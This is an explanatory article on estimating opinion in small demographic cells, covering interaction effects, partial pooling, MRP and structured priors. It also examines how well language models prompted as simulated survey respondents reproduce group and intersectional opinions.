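# Interaction effects in small demographic groups, and whether language models can estimate them

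## Cells, main effects and interactions

An interaction effect is the difference between the joint effect of two or more factors and the sum of their separate effects. In opinion research, the factors are usually demographic traits such as age, sex, race, religion or party. For example, women may favour a policy more than men do, and older people may favour it more than younger people do. If older women's support is higher or lower than those two differences together would suggest, the gap is an interaction between age and sex.

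Interactions matter most in groups too small for a survey to measure well. A national poll of a few thousand people includes plenty of women and Republicans but only a few dozen Black Republicans, and fewer still of a particular age or religion. Survey statisticians estimate such groups by drawing on data from similar ones. More recently, researchers have tried prompting a large language model, a program trained to continue text, to answer as a member of the group would. The accuracy of either method depends on how people's traits combine.

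### A two-by-two table

A cell is a group of people who share one value on each of two or more demographic variables, such as women aged 50 or over. Suppose that a survey asks about a new tax, that it reaches equal numbers of people in four cells, and that these percentages support the tax:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Women | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Average | 45 | 70 | 57.5 |

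A main effect is how much an answer shifts with one trait, averaged over the other traits. Here the main effect of sex is 15 points (65 against 50) and the main effect of age is 25 points (70 against 45).

The additive prediction is the result expected for a cell if the separate shifts for its traits added up. Among men under 50, 40 per cent support the tax. Support is 10 points higher among women under 50 and 20 points higher among older men. Adding both shifts to 40 gives a prediction of 70 per cent for older women, but 80 per cent of them support the tax, so the interaction is 10 points. The interaction is also a difference of differences: the gap between women and men is 20 points among the old and 10 among the young, and 20 − 10 = 10. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), an introduction for epidemiologists, expresses this as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where the subscripts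 mark whether each of two factors is present.

The size of the interaction depends on the starting point. The average of all four cells is 57.5 per cent. Women are 7.5 points above that average and older people are 12.5 points above it, so the additive prediction for older women is 77.5 per cent, and their cell departs from it by only 2.5 points. Each of the other cells also departs from its prediction by 2.5 points, and the difference of differences adds the sizes of all four departures.

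Questions with several answer options need the same sum for every option. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) adds the shares of the two traits' groups that chose an option, then subtracts the share of the whole population that chose it. For older women in the table, that is 65 + 70 − 57.5, again 77.5. The rule works best when the traits are unrelated. Race and party are correlated in the United States, so the average answer of Black respondents already reflects their party to some extent, and adding a party shift can count part of it twice.

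### The choice of scale

Whether two traits interact can depend on the scale used. Suppose the cell for people with neither trait is at 80 per cent, and the two cells for people with only one trait are each at 90 per cent. On the percentage scale, each trait is associated with an increase of 10 points, so addition predicts 100 per cent for people with both. If the first cell were at 75 per cent, the prediction would be 105 per cent, which is impossible.

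Statistical models of yes-or-no answers avoid such results by using a scale without ends, usually log-odds, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains for psychological data. The odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no, so 80 per cent means odds of 4 and 90 per cent means odds of 9. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and adding them is equivalent to multiplying odds. Here each trait raises the odds from 4 to 9, multiplying them by 2.25, so the predicted odds for people with both traits are 4 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 20.25, or about 95 per cent. If 95 per cent of the fourth cell say yes, there is an interaction of −5 points on the percentage scale and practically none in log-odds. The two methods disagree because these cells are close to 100 per cent. From cells at 40, 50 and 50 per cent, both predict 60.

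An interaction can even have opposite signs on the additive and ratio scales. In lung-cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk was 0.11 per cent for people with neither exposure, 0.95 for smokers, 0.67 for people who had worked with or lived near asbestos, and 4.5 for people with both exposures. Adding the separate increases to the baseline gives 1.5 per cent, 3 points below the actual risk, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale. Multiplying the separate risk ratios gives about 53 times the baseline risk, but the actual risk was 41 times the baseline, so the interaction is negative on the ratio scale. VanderWeele and Knol add that if both factors affect the outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of these scales. A reader who is told that there is an interaction, but not on which scale, therefore learns little more than that both factors affect the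 outcome.

Some interactions survive any change of scale that keeps the percentages in order. If support rose with age among women and fell among men, no such change could make the two age effects alike. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* concludes that an order-preserving transformation can remove an interaction unless its lines cross on a graph. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* reaches a similar conclusion about genes whose effect changes sign with the environment.

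The percentage scale suits most uses of a poll, because the reader wants to know how many people in a group hold a view. VanderWeele and Knol defend its use in medicine on similar grounds. If a drug raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 per cent in one group and from 4 to 10 per cent in another, the ratio is 2.5 in both, but 100 doses cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second. Log-odds are useful for fitting models because they never produce percentages below 0 or above 100. Answers that are nearly additive on one scale are not necessarily so on the other, especially on questions where almost everyone agrees.

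### Too few people in each cell

The number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe respondents of the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults run by the Pew Research Center, by age (4 values), gender (2), race (6), income (5), party (3), religion (5) and education (6), which makes 21,600 possible cells. The survey rounds in their study had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents, so even the largest had fewer than one respondent for every two cells. Crossing only two variables at a time leaves 405 groups, but their sizes are very unequal, and a single round includes roughly thirty Black Republicans. Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, call this the sparse cell problem. They say that the usual remedy is shrinkage, or partial pooling, and that low response rates, now routinely below 10%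 in telephone surveys, make the problem worse.

The standard error of a percentage is the typical distance by which chance alone moves a sample away from the truth. For a share p among n respondents, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a 50 per cent share and 30 respondents, it is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval then runs from 32 to 68 per cent, which covers everything from clear opposition to clear support. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would require about 280 respondents in the cell, and so a survey about nine times as large unless the pollster oversampled the group.

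Interactions are harder to measure again. Take N respondents in four equal cells, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single answer (0.5 for a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly). A main effect compares one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The difference of differences combines four averages, each from N/4 people, and the uncertainty of all four adds up:

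√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

That is twice as much. With 1,000 respondents the standard error is about 3.2 points for a main effect and 6.3 for the interaction.

Suppose also that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of what it is for the main effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, restoring that ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many respondents. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) derives this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. By his calculation, a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the main effect has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the interaction, and interactions that reach statistical significance overstate the true one more than threefold on average. In the survey of 1,000, a real interaction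 of about 4.5 points would be published, if at all, as about 15 points.

The figure of 16 depends on the assumed sizes of the main effect and the interaction. If a trait is associated with a 10-point difference in one group and a 30-point difference in another, the interaction is as large as the main effect and, by Gelman's calculation, estimating it takes only four times the sample. If the differences are 0 and 40 points, the interaction is twice the main effect and the same sample is enough. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also ties the expected size to the interaction's shape, and warns that interactions are often modest. Their size in public opinion has to be measured.

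Equal cells are also a generous assumption, because in a real survey the smallest cell contributes most of the error. If a survey includes thirty Black Republicans and their opinion is evenly split, the difference of differences for race and party has a standard error of at least 9 points, however many white Democrats the pollster interviews. The survey could not reliably detect a 5-point interaction.

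### Simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a person or group with a given demographic profile. The prompt, the text that the model receives, contains the profile and the survey question. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, short first-person backstories assembled from the answers of real survey participants, with lines such as "Racially, I am white." Rennard and Xypolopoulos instead prompt the model to act as an expert demographic researcher and name the group's traits. Either way, the researcher then has to turn the output into a distribution of answers, and there are three common ways to do so.

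With one persona per call, the model plays one person and picks one option, and the researcher repeats this many times and counts the answers. The procedure imitates a survey, but it works only if repeated calls vary as people do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with gpt-4o, a later OpenAI model, by putting the same question to the same persona 50 times. In 57 per cent of the persona–question pairs, they got the same answer every time. The problem also appears outside opinion questions. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78 per cent of calls. Instruction tuning, the later stage of training that makes a model follow requests, seems to make the problem worse, since in three model families the tuned version reproduced a stated distribution less accurately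 than the untuned one.

Requesting a distribution avoids repeated draws, because the researcher asks in one call how the group would divide among the options. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, for example, have the model allot 1,000 hypothetical respondents. Jang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 questions from Pew surveys, using total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for one distribution to match another. Counting personas' answers gave a distance of 0.46 from the real results, and requesting a distribution gave 0.22. The request was for the public as a whole, with no profile in the prompt, so this is not direct evidence about small cells. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural-science tests, also reports better results from requested distributions for most general-purpose models, though models trained on behavioural data tended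 to do better when sampled. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) combines the two methods by having every persona return a distribution and averaging the results.

Researchers can use the probabilities a language model gives to the answer options, without having it write an answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The researcher labels the options A, B, C and so on, reads off the probabilities of those letters and rescales them to sum to one. Argyle and colleagues did much the same with the names of presidential candidates. But *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) points out that the providers of many leading models restrict access to these probabilities, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the probabilities are usually concentrated on a few options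 far more than people's answers are.

The choice of readout can matter a great deal. For *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) generated 32 million answers to four political surveys from the United States and Germany, using ten openly available models and eight ways of extracting an answer. Distributions requested from the models matched subgroups well throughout. Compared with first-token probabilities, they reduced the total variation distance by about 0.30 for the 2025 German election, but by only 0.03 for the 2016 American election, which was not statistically significant. The study formed subgroups from one trait at a time, such as women or residents of one state, so it did not test which readout is best for combinations of traits.

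Earlier validation has a similar gap. Argyle and colleagues considered intersections such as Black immigrants and female Republicans, but their table of agreement on vote choice reports one trait at a time. Success on single traits does not guarantee success on a cell, because a model can get the main effects wrong or combine them differently from the way they combine in people's answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos insist on keeping these two failures separate. In the tax example, one model might put women 10 points too high in both age groups, at 60 and 90 per cent, and still reproduce the 10-point interaction exactly. Another might answer correctly for women (65) and for people of 50 and over (70), then return 70 instead of 80 for older women, as if the prompt had not mentioned their sex.

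## How survey statistics estimates a group with few respondents

Suppose a poll reaches 30 people in a cell, and 30 per cent of them support a policy, compared with 45 per cent of the whole sample. The pollster can report the cell's own average, which is correct on average over many polls but has a standard error of about 8 points in any one of them. Reporting the overall average instead removes most of that chance error, but it also erases any real difference between the cell and everyone else. A third option is to take a weighted average of the two figures. Small-area estimation, the branch of survey statistics that deals with places or groups whose own samples are too small to rely on alone, is largely about how to choose the weights.

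Partial pooling pulls a cell's own average toward a model's prediction, more strongly the fewer respondents the cell has. The formula is

estimate = w × cell average + (1 − w) × model prediction,

w = between-cell variance / (between-cell variance + sampling variance).

The sampling variance is the square of the standard error, so for a share p among n respondents it is p(1 − p)/n. The between-cell variance is the square of the typical distance between the cells' true values and the model's predictions for them. The prediction may be the overall average or come from a regression on the cell's traits.

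For example, a cell might have a predicted share of 45 per cent and an observed share of 30 per cent. If the between-cell standard deviation is 5 points, the between-cell variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. With 30 respondents, the sampling variance is 0.3 × 0.7/30 = 0.007, so the weight on the observed share is w = 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.007) = 0.26. The estimate is 0.26 × 30 + 0.74 × 45, or about 41 per cent. With 300 respondents, the sampling variance falls to 0.0007, w rises to 0.78 and the estimate is about 33 per cent.

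| Respondents in the cell | w | Estimate (%) | Standard error of the cell's own average (points) | Typical error of the mixture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | – | 5.0 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 41 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| 84 | 0.50 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 33 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The last column is the square root of w times the sampling variance, or the between-cell spread if the cell is empty. It is correct only if the spread of 5 points is right. Pooling halves the error for a cell with 30 respondents and makes little difference for one with 300. Si (2022), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, writes the same weight as 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the variance of individual answers divided by n times the between-cell variance. Here δ = 0.21/(0.0025n) = 84/n, so the prediction counts for as much as 84 respondents would.

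The estimate depends heavily on the between-cell spread. With 30 respondents, it would be 44 per cent if the spread were 2 points and 36 per cent if the spread were 10. A statistician can't learn the spread from a single cell, but can estimate it from how widely the averages of many cells scatter.

### From Stein's paradox to small places

In 1955 the statistician Charles Stein proved that when someone estimates three or more averages at once, there is a method with lower expected total squared error than reporting each average as measured, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1977) explained this result, known as Stein's paradox, in a popular article.

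Efron and Morris (1975) had already tried the method on baseball in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They took 18 major-league players after their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages (the share of attempts that were hits) for the rest of the season. On a scale where chance alone gives the averages a variance of 1, the observed variance among the players was about 1.1, so luck could account for most of the differences between them. The method therefore gave each player's own average a weight of 0.21 and the group's average 0.79. This weighted average was more accurate than the player's own early average for 15 of the 18 players, and it reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01.

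One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter whom Efron and Morris had included as a hard case. He was batting .400, the method lowered his estimate to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris then limited how far any estimate could move from the player's own average. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations, Clemente's estimate was .351, while the total error for all 18 players rose only to about 5.8. Pooling survey cells likewise lowers the total error across all cells, but it can make the estimate worse for a cell that really is unusual, such as one with a large interaction.

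When groups have samples of different sizes, their estimates need different weights. Efron and Morris showed this with rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, each compared with the rate expected from the ages of the people tested. One city's rate was 29 per cent above expectation with a standard error of 30 points, and pooling reduced the excess to 3.5 per cent. Another city's rate was 21 per cent above expectation with a standard error of 4 points, and pooling reduced the excess only to 19 per cent.

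Fay and Herriot brought the idea into official statistics in 1979. The US government was sharing federal revenue with local governments, and the Census Bureau had to estimate income per head for all of them, including villages of a few hundred people. Fay (2024), in *The Area-Level Model*, recalls that for places with fewer than 500 inhabitants the Bureau had been using the county's figure instead of the place's own sample. He and Herriot fitted a regression to the small places, using county income, housing values and tax records, and pulled each place's sample figure toward its own prediction:

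estimate = prediction + w × (sample figure − prediction).

This is the formula given earlier, rearranged. The regression improves on the baseball example, where the estimates for all 18 players moved toward one common average, by moving each village's estimate toward its own predicted income, which is higher for villages with more expensive houses. The pooled figures had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages. The Bureau adopted them, and also used them to replace the sample figures for places of 500 to 999 people.

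A further problem with opinion polls is that the people who answer are not a fair cross-section of the population. The usual correction is poststratification, which divides the population into categories, estimates the answers in each, and weights each estimate by the category's share of the population. It works poorly when some categories have few respondents or none. In *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (1997), Gelman and Little addressed this by making the estimates with a regression that pools information across categories, which let them use many more categories than before. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004) applied this method to polls taken before the US elections of 1988 and 1992 and compared the resulting state estimates with the actual votes. Their model did better than the models political scientists commonly used. The method is now called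 multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP.

### MRP step by step

MRP requires two sets of data. One is a survey that records each respondent's answer and traits. The other, usually from a census, gives the number of people in the population with each combination of those traits.

The regression comes first. Stan's *Multilevel regression and poststratification*, a chapter in the guide to a programming language for statistical models, uses four age groups, two sexes, five income groups and 50 states:

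log-odds of a yes = α + β(age) + γ(sex) + δ(income) + ε(state).

Here α is a starting level, and each other term is the shift for one trait. The model is multilevel because it treats the 50 state shifts as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and estimates its spread along with the shifts. It does the same for age, sex and income. If the states hardly differ, the estimated spread is small and every state's estimated shift is near zero. If they differ a lot, the estimate for a state with many respondents is close to the shift in its own data.

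Most applications also give the model outside information about each state. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) centres each state's shift on a prediction from its region, its vote in the previous presidential election and its share of religious conservatives. The estimate for a state with three respondents then moves toward that prediction.

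The fitted model gives a prediction for every cell. Suppose α is −0.2 and the shifts are +0.5 for people over 65, +0.1 for women, −0.3 for the highest income group and +0.3 for Vermont. The log-odds for rich older women in Vermont are 0.4, which is a probability of 60 per cent. The calculation works even if the poll reached no such woman, because the model estimates each of the four shifts from other respondents.

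This basic version gives the additive prediction on the log-odds scale. The cell has no term of its own, so unless the analyst adds interaction terms, the estimate cannot include an interaction, however many respondents the cell has. Si's version includes a separate deviation for each cell and pulls it toward zero, as the first formula describes.

Poststratification is the last step. The estimate for any group made up of several cells is the average of their predictions, weighted by population counts. Suppose a pollster wants the opinion of older people in one state:

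| Cell | Respondents | Model's prediction (%) | People in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a degree | 0 | 40 | 50,000 |
| Men with a degree | 6 | 60 | 20,000 |
| Women without a degree | 10 | 50 | 100,000 |
| Women with a degree | 14 | 70 | 30,000 |

Multiplying each prediction by its population count gives 20,000 + 12,000 + 50,000 + 21,000 = 103,000 supporters among 200,000 people, or 51.5 per cent. Weighting the same predictions by the number of respondents would give 61 per cent, because graduates are two thirds of the sample but a quarter of the population. The men without a degree count for 50,000 people although none of them answered.

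If the group of interest is a single cell of the model, there is nothing to add up, so the estimate comes from the regression alone and does not use the census counts. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, points this out about a Korean survey divided only by sex and age.

### What borrowing strength consists of

Borrowing strength means using data from similar cells to improve the estimate for one cell. MRP does this through parameters that the cells share. The model in the Stan guide has 4 × 2 × 5 × 50 = 2,000 cells but only 4 + 2 + 5 + 50 = 61 shifts. A poll of 10,000 people would have an average of 200 respondents per state but only five per cell. An answer from a rich older woman in Vermont helps estimate the shifts for her age, sex, income and state, and those shifts affect the prediction for every cell that shares at least one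 of these traits.

The analyst can also specify which cells should most influence each other's estimates. The basic model treats people in their seventies as no more closely related to people in their sixties than to people in their twenties. Gao and colleagues instead made each age group's shift depend on the shift of the group before it. They found that this produced smaller errors than treating the age groups as unrelated, in simulated surveys where people over 60 made up from 5 to 82 per cent of the sample.

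Another component is a pooling weight, which sets how far to trust a cell with 30 respondents. The analyst estimates this weight from the data instead of choosing it in advance. Chance alone would scatter the cells' averages by a known amount, and any scatter beyond that is evidence of real differences between them. The baseball players' averages had little excess scatter, so the weight on each player's own record was small. Estimating the weight requires enough groups. Fifty states give a fair idea of how much states vary, but two sexes provide almost no information about how much sexes vary. The Stan guide warns that with few groups the analyst has to supply strong assumptions about the spread.

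The remaining component is a stated uncertainty. The calculation that gives 41 per cent for the cell of 30 also gives a typical error of 4.3 points, which shows that the estimate is rough. A cell with no respondents gets a wider interval than one with many. Researchers can test the stated error by checking how often the intervals contain the true value in cases where it is known.

### Where the estimates go wrong

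Pooling assumes that a cell resembles the others once the model has accounted for its traits. If the cell differs, pooling moves its estimate toward the wrong value, as it did for Clemente, and moves it most of the way when there are few respondents. Si calls this over-shrinking. She recommends adding variables that explain why the cell differs, or replacing the normal distribution with one that shrinks small deviations strongly and large ones very little. Both remedies require evidence that the cell is unusual, which 30 respondents may not provide.

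A different problem arises when the people who answer are unlike others in the same cell. Gao and colleagues note that poststratification assumes the sample represents the population within each cell. When it does not, Si's analysis gives the error as the share of the cell that would not respond, multiplied by the difference in opinion between those who would respond and those who would not. Suppose 10 per cent of a cell would answer a poll, and 60 per cent of them support a policy, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. The cell's estimated average is then too high by 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. A larger sample of the same kind of people does not reduce this error. It puts more weight on the cell's own biased average and shrinks the stated margin of error.

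The only way to correct this problem is to divide people by the traits that separate those who answer from those who do not. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* cites an earlier study of online polls, which found that accuracy depended much more on the choice of variables than on the method of adjustment. Variables related to politics did better than demographic ones alone. The study left out MRP, largely because MRP needs a separate model for every survey question.

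Poststratification needs a count for every combination of traits, which is hard to get when the traits include political variables. The US census does not ask about party or religion, so it has no count of Black Republicans by age and state. Totals for each trait are not enough to work out the missing counts. In a district of 100,000 adults with 10,000 Black residents and 40,000 Republicans, the number of Black Republicans could be anything from 0 to 10,000. Treating the traits as unrelated would give 4,000, which is far too many if most Black residents are Democrats. An older method called raking needs only the total for each trait and adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches those totals, but Gao and colleagues note that this ignores interactions. Analysts can also estimate the missing counts from a large survey, which adds some sampling error.

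Finally, the prediction may be poor. An estimate for a very small cell consists almost entirely of the prediction, so a model with weak predictors will produce nearly the same estimate for all such cells.

### A test on 89 questions

In *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, Buttice and Highton (2013) ran the largest early test of how often this happens, using US states. They took 89 policy questions from large academic surveys, each asked of at least 25,000 people. They treated all the respondents to a question as the population, which gave them a "true" opinion for every state. For each question, they then drew 200 random samples of 1,500 people, the size of an ordinary national poll, and used MRP to estimate every state's opinion from each sample. The regression used age, education, gender and race, along with each state's presidential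 vote and share of religious conservatives.

The average correlation between the estimates and the true state values ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56. It was below 0.50 for 33 of the 89 questions. MRP did well on abortion, gay rights and stem-cell research, where the average correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.51 for the other questions. Earlier tests had covered only a handful of questions, several of them on these same subjects, which helps to explain their more favorable conclusions.

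Two factors accounted for most of the variation: how well the state-level predictors matched true state opinion, and how much opinion varied between states compared with within them. How well the respondents' own traits predicted their answers made little difference. Buttice and Highton checked this in simulations in which they set both factors. The average correlation was 0.17 with both low, 0.61 or 0.66 with one high, and 0.87 with both high. Uncertainty intervals meant to contain the truth 90 per cent of the time did so between 79 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, and the rates for individual states varied more.

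Larger samples helped, although 3,000 respondents were hardly better than 1,500. With 10,000, the average correlation over the 89 questions rose from 0.58 to 0.75. The older practice of reporting each state's own average usually did even worse than MRP where MRP did badly.

The political scientists Jeff Lax, Justin Phillips and Yair Ghitza replied in *Mister P* (2013), a post on Gelman's blog. They objected mainly that the "true" values were themselves noisy. Even a survey of 25,000 people includes few from the smallest states, and an estimate cannot correlate perfectly with a benchmark that contains random error. Lax and Phillips judged that the real correlations were about a third higher than reported. They put the benchmark's average reliability at about 0.8 in one of the surveys. The standard correction, dividing by the square root of the reliability, would then add only about 12 per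 cent, so a third seems too high unless many questions had much noisier benchmarks. Ghitza reanalysed the data, using MRP on the full surveys as the truth and census counts as weights, and found correlations about 40 per cent higher. He conceded that some readers might think this favoured MRP. But he argued that using MRP as the truth amounted at worst to weighting the survey responses, because the model includes a term for each state.

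Buttice and Highton (2013) replied that considerable variation remained even in Ghitza's version. They added that the correction does not help a researcher judge the quality of MRP estimates from a single sample without knowing the true values. Buttice and Highton had tried several ways of doing this, and none worked consistently. Lax and Phillips accepted that the problem was real, but they were more hopeful about diagnostic tests and thought that careful researchers could usually find a good state-level predictor. For small national samples, they expected a typical error of about 2.7 points per state, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

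Those figures are for states, and demographic cells are probably harder to estimate. Every state has a public election result that can be used as a predictor, but no official count records how Black Republicans or Hispanic women over seventy voted. Ghitza added that interaction terms, which Lax and Phillips considered unnecessary for whole states, can matter much more for subgroups within a state.

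## How multilevel models estimate interactions

The regression in the Stan guide has a shift for each trait but none for combinations of traits, so its predictions are additive in log-odds. In the tax example, support was 40 per cent among men under 50, 60 among older men, 50 among women under 50 and 80 among older women. Suppose a very large survey reaches equal numbers in the four cells and finds exactly these shares. A regression with only main effects for age and sex cannot match all four. It gives 37, 63, 53 and 77 per cent, each off by about 3 points.

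When the cells are unequal in size, most of the error falls on the smallest. With 1,000 respondents in each of the first three cells and 30 older women, the same regression gives 70 per cent for older women, which is 10 points too low. Its estimates for the other three cells are within half a point of the survey's figures. The large cells determine the shifts for age and sex, and the regression adds those shifts together to estimate the small cell. A survey ten times as large, with the same proportions, would give the same estimate.

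### A shift for every combination

The remedy is to add a term for each pair of traits:

log-odds of a yes = α + β(age) + γ(sex) + ζ(age, sex).

Here ζ has a separate value for every combination of age group and sex, and it measures how far that combination departs from the sum of its main effects. A term for three traits measures how far a combination of all three departs from what the single traits and pairs predict together.

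The Stan guide's example has 61 shifts for single traits. Including every pair of traits would add 588 more, and every triple another 1,940. An ordinary regression cannot estimate so many from a poll of 1,500 people. A multilevel model can, because it pools the shifts for each pair of traits, such as the 200 for age and state, as it does for a single trait. Statisticians call such a batch of shifts a random effect. The model estimates one standard deviation, σ, for each batch.

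This σ determines how much of an apparent interaction the model keeps. The share kept is the partial-pooling weight, σ² / (σ² + sampling variance), calculated here on the log-odds scale, where the sampling variance is about 1/(np(1 − p)). For a sample of 30 older women, 80 per cent of whom support the tax, the sampling variance is about 1/(30 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.21. The table shows the model's estimate for older women if 80 per cent of those sampled support the tax and the other three cells are large enough to fix the additive prediction at 69 per cent.

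| σ for the age-by-sex shifts | No older women in the sample | 30 older women | 300 older women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (main effects only) | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 70 | 73 |
| 0.3 | 69 | 73 | 78 |
| 0.6 | 69 | 76 | 79 |

As with single traits, the model estimates σ from the scatter of the whole batch. If the 200 combinations of age and state differ from their additive predictions by no more than chance would produce, the model removes nearly all of the interactions between age and state, even if one of the 200 is real. The tax example has only four combinations of age and sex, so its result depends mostly on the prior, the distribution the analyst assumes for σ before seeing the data.

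A poorly chosen prior for σ can make the estimated shifts too small or too large. Goplerud (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, explains that with a flat prior, the best single estimate of σ can be exactly zero, which sets every shift in the batch to zero. This happens fairly often with a popular program for fitting multilevel models. An earlier version of Goplerud's own method had the opposite problem. Its prior gave a probability of only about 0.0003 to a σ of 0.25 or less (0.25 in log-odds is about 6 points for a share near 50 per cent), so the method kept too much noise in batches where the true interactions were small.

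### Turnout and votes in 2004 and 2008

Yair Ghitza and Andrew Gelman (2013), in *Deep Interactions with MRP*, used this approach to estimate turnout and vote choice in small groups at the 2004 and 2008 US presidential elections. Their main model crossed state, ethnicity and income. Goplerud, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse Multilevel Regression (and Poststratification (sMRP))*, describe the model as having a random effect for each crossing of these variables, so income and ethnicity together had 20 shifts, one per combination.

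Ghitza and Gelman built the model in steps. A simple version let the overall level differ by state but gave income the same slope in every state. The next version let the slope vary by state, and the full model added shifts for combinations of categories, so that support did not have to rise or fall steadily with income. They checked the model by plotting its estimates for many subgroups beside the raw survey averages and looking for patterns in the data that the estimates lacked. They also adjusted the estimates to match each state's known turnout and vote. This corrects the state's total but does not show whether the model divides that total correctly among ethnic and income groups.

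Ghitza and Gelman found that the rise in turnout between the two elections was mostly confined to African Americans and young members of other minorities, with little change among whites. Commentators had attributed it to young voters in general. A model with only one shift for youth and one for each ethnic group would have assigned part of the increase among young minority voters to young whites.

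Ghitza and Gelman used three traits but wrote that they would have liked to add sex, age and education, which the survey organisations used in their weights. The main obstacle was computing time, since a single model with many interactions could take hours to fit. Goplerud's method takes about 30 seconds for a sample of 10,000. It uses variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution of the estimates with the closest one of a simpler form. Its point estimates are very similar to the exact ones, but it tends to understate their uncertainty.

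### Structured priors

In the models described so far, the analyst chooses which interactions to include, and the model estimates each batch's σ separately. A structured prior adds information about how the batches, or the shifts within a batch, relate to each other.

In *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference*, Si, Trangucci and colleagues (2017) assume that traits with large main effects tend to have large interactions too. Their model gives each trait a scale, which measures how much opinion varies with that trait. The scale of an interaction is the product of its traits' scales, multiplied by a common factor for all interactions of the same order. If the scales for age and race are 0.8 and 0.5 and the common factor is 0.5, the scale for their interaction is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If race hardly matters and its scale is 0.01, the interaction's scale is 0.004. If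 a trait has no main effect, the model drops all its interactions too.

Si and colleagues tested the prior on simulated answers for real New Yorkers, using their traits from census data. The first test divided people into 100 cells by age, ethnicity and education, and the simulated answers depended on all main effects and all two-way and three-way interactions. They drew 500 samples of about 2,300 people, each with between 7 and 20 empty cells. For young non-white adults, the model's typical error was 0.07, on a scale where individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 around their cell's average. The error was 0.10 with poststratification weights and 0.17 with raking. However, a model with unrelated priors for each batch also had an error of 0.07. Most cells had enough respondents that the choice of prior made little difference.

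The second test had far more empty cells. Eight traits gave 48,000 possible combinations, and the sample of 6,374 people fell into only 1,925 of them, 1,096 of which had a single respondent. The structured prior correctly reduced the scales of the three irrelevant traits to 0.003 or less and the scales of all interactions to about 0.0001 or less. Its standard errors for individual cells were generally smaller than those with unrelated priors, which gave unstable variance estimates and could make some interactions appear larger than the main effects.

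This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the simulated answers in the second test depended on main effects alone, so the test could not show whether the prior obscures real interactions. Si and colleagues say they reached the same conclusions with other sets of traits in the simulation, but they give detailed results only for this one. *Survey Statistics*, a post on Gelman's blog, also notes that Si and colleagues did not repeat their full comparison of the methods' errors for the case with many empty cells.

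The prior is least suitable when two traits matter only in combination. Suppose 70 per cent of young men and older women support a policy, but only 30 per cent of young women and older men. If the four groups are equally large, support is 50 per cent among men, women, the young and the old. Neither trait has a main effect, so the prior pulls the 40-point interaction towards zero. In the published version of *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference*, Si and colleagues acknowledge this exception but say they saw no strong evidence of it in their applications.

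They applied the method to a survey of life satisfaction among 2,002 New Yorkers. They removed the traits that did not predict the answers, and the remaining four formed 500 cells, 141 of them empty. The survey included 57 Black respondents in the lowest income group. On a scale from 1 to 10, this group's estimated average satisfaction was 7.01 with the model (standard error 0.18) and 7.16 with poststratification weights (standard error 0.29). The model's smaller standard error is an advantage only if its assumptions hold, and there is no known true value to check the estimates against.

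Gao and colleagues use a different kind of structure, the order of the categories. They centre each age group's shift on that of the next younger group, multiplied by ρ, which sets how strongly neighbours resemble each other. With ρ fixed at 1 (a random walk), an age group without respondents gets the same estimate as its neighbour, with some added uncertainty. The usual model would give that group a shift of zero, the average of all the age groups.

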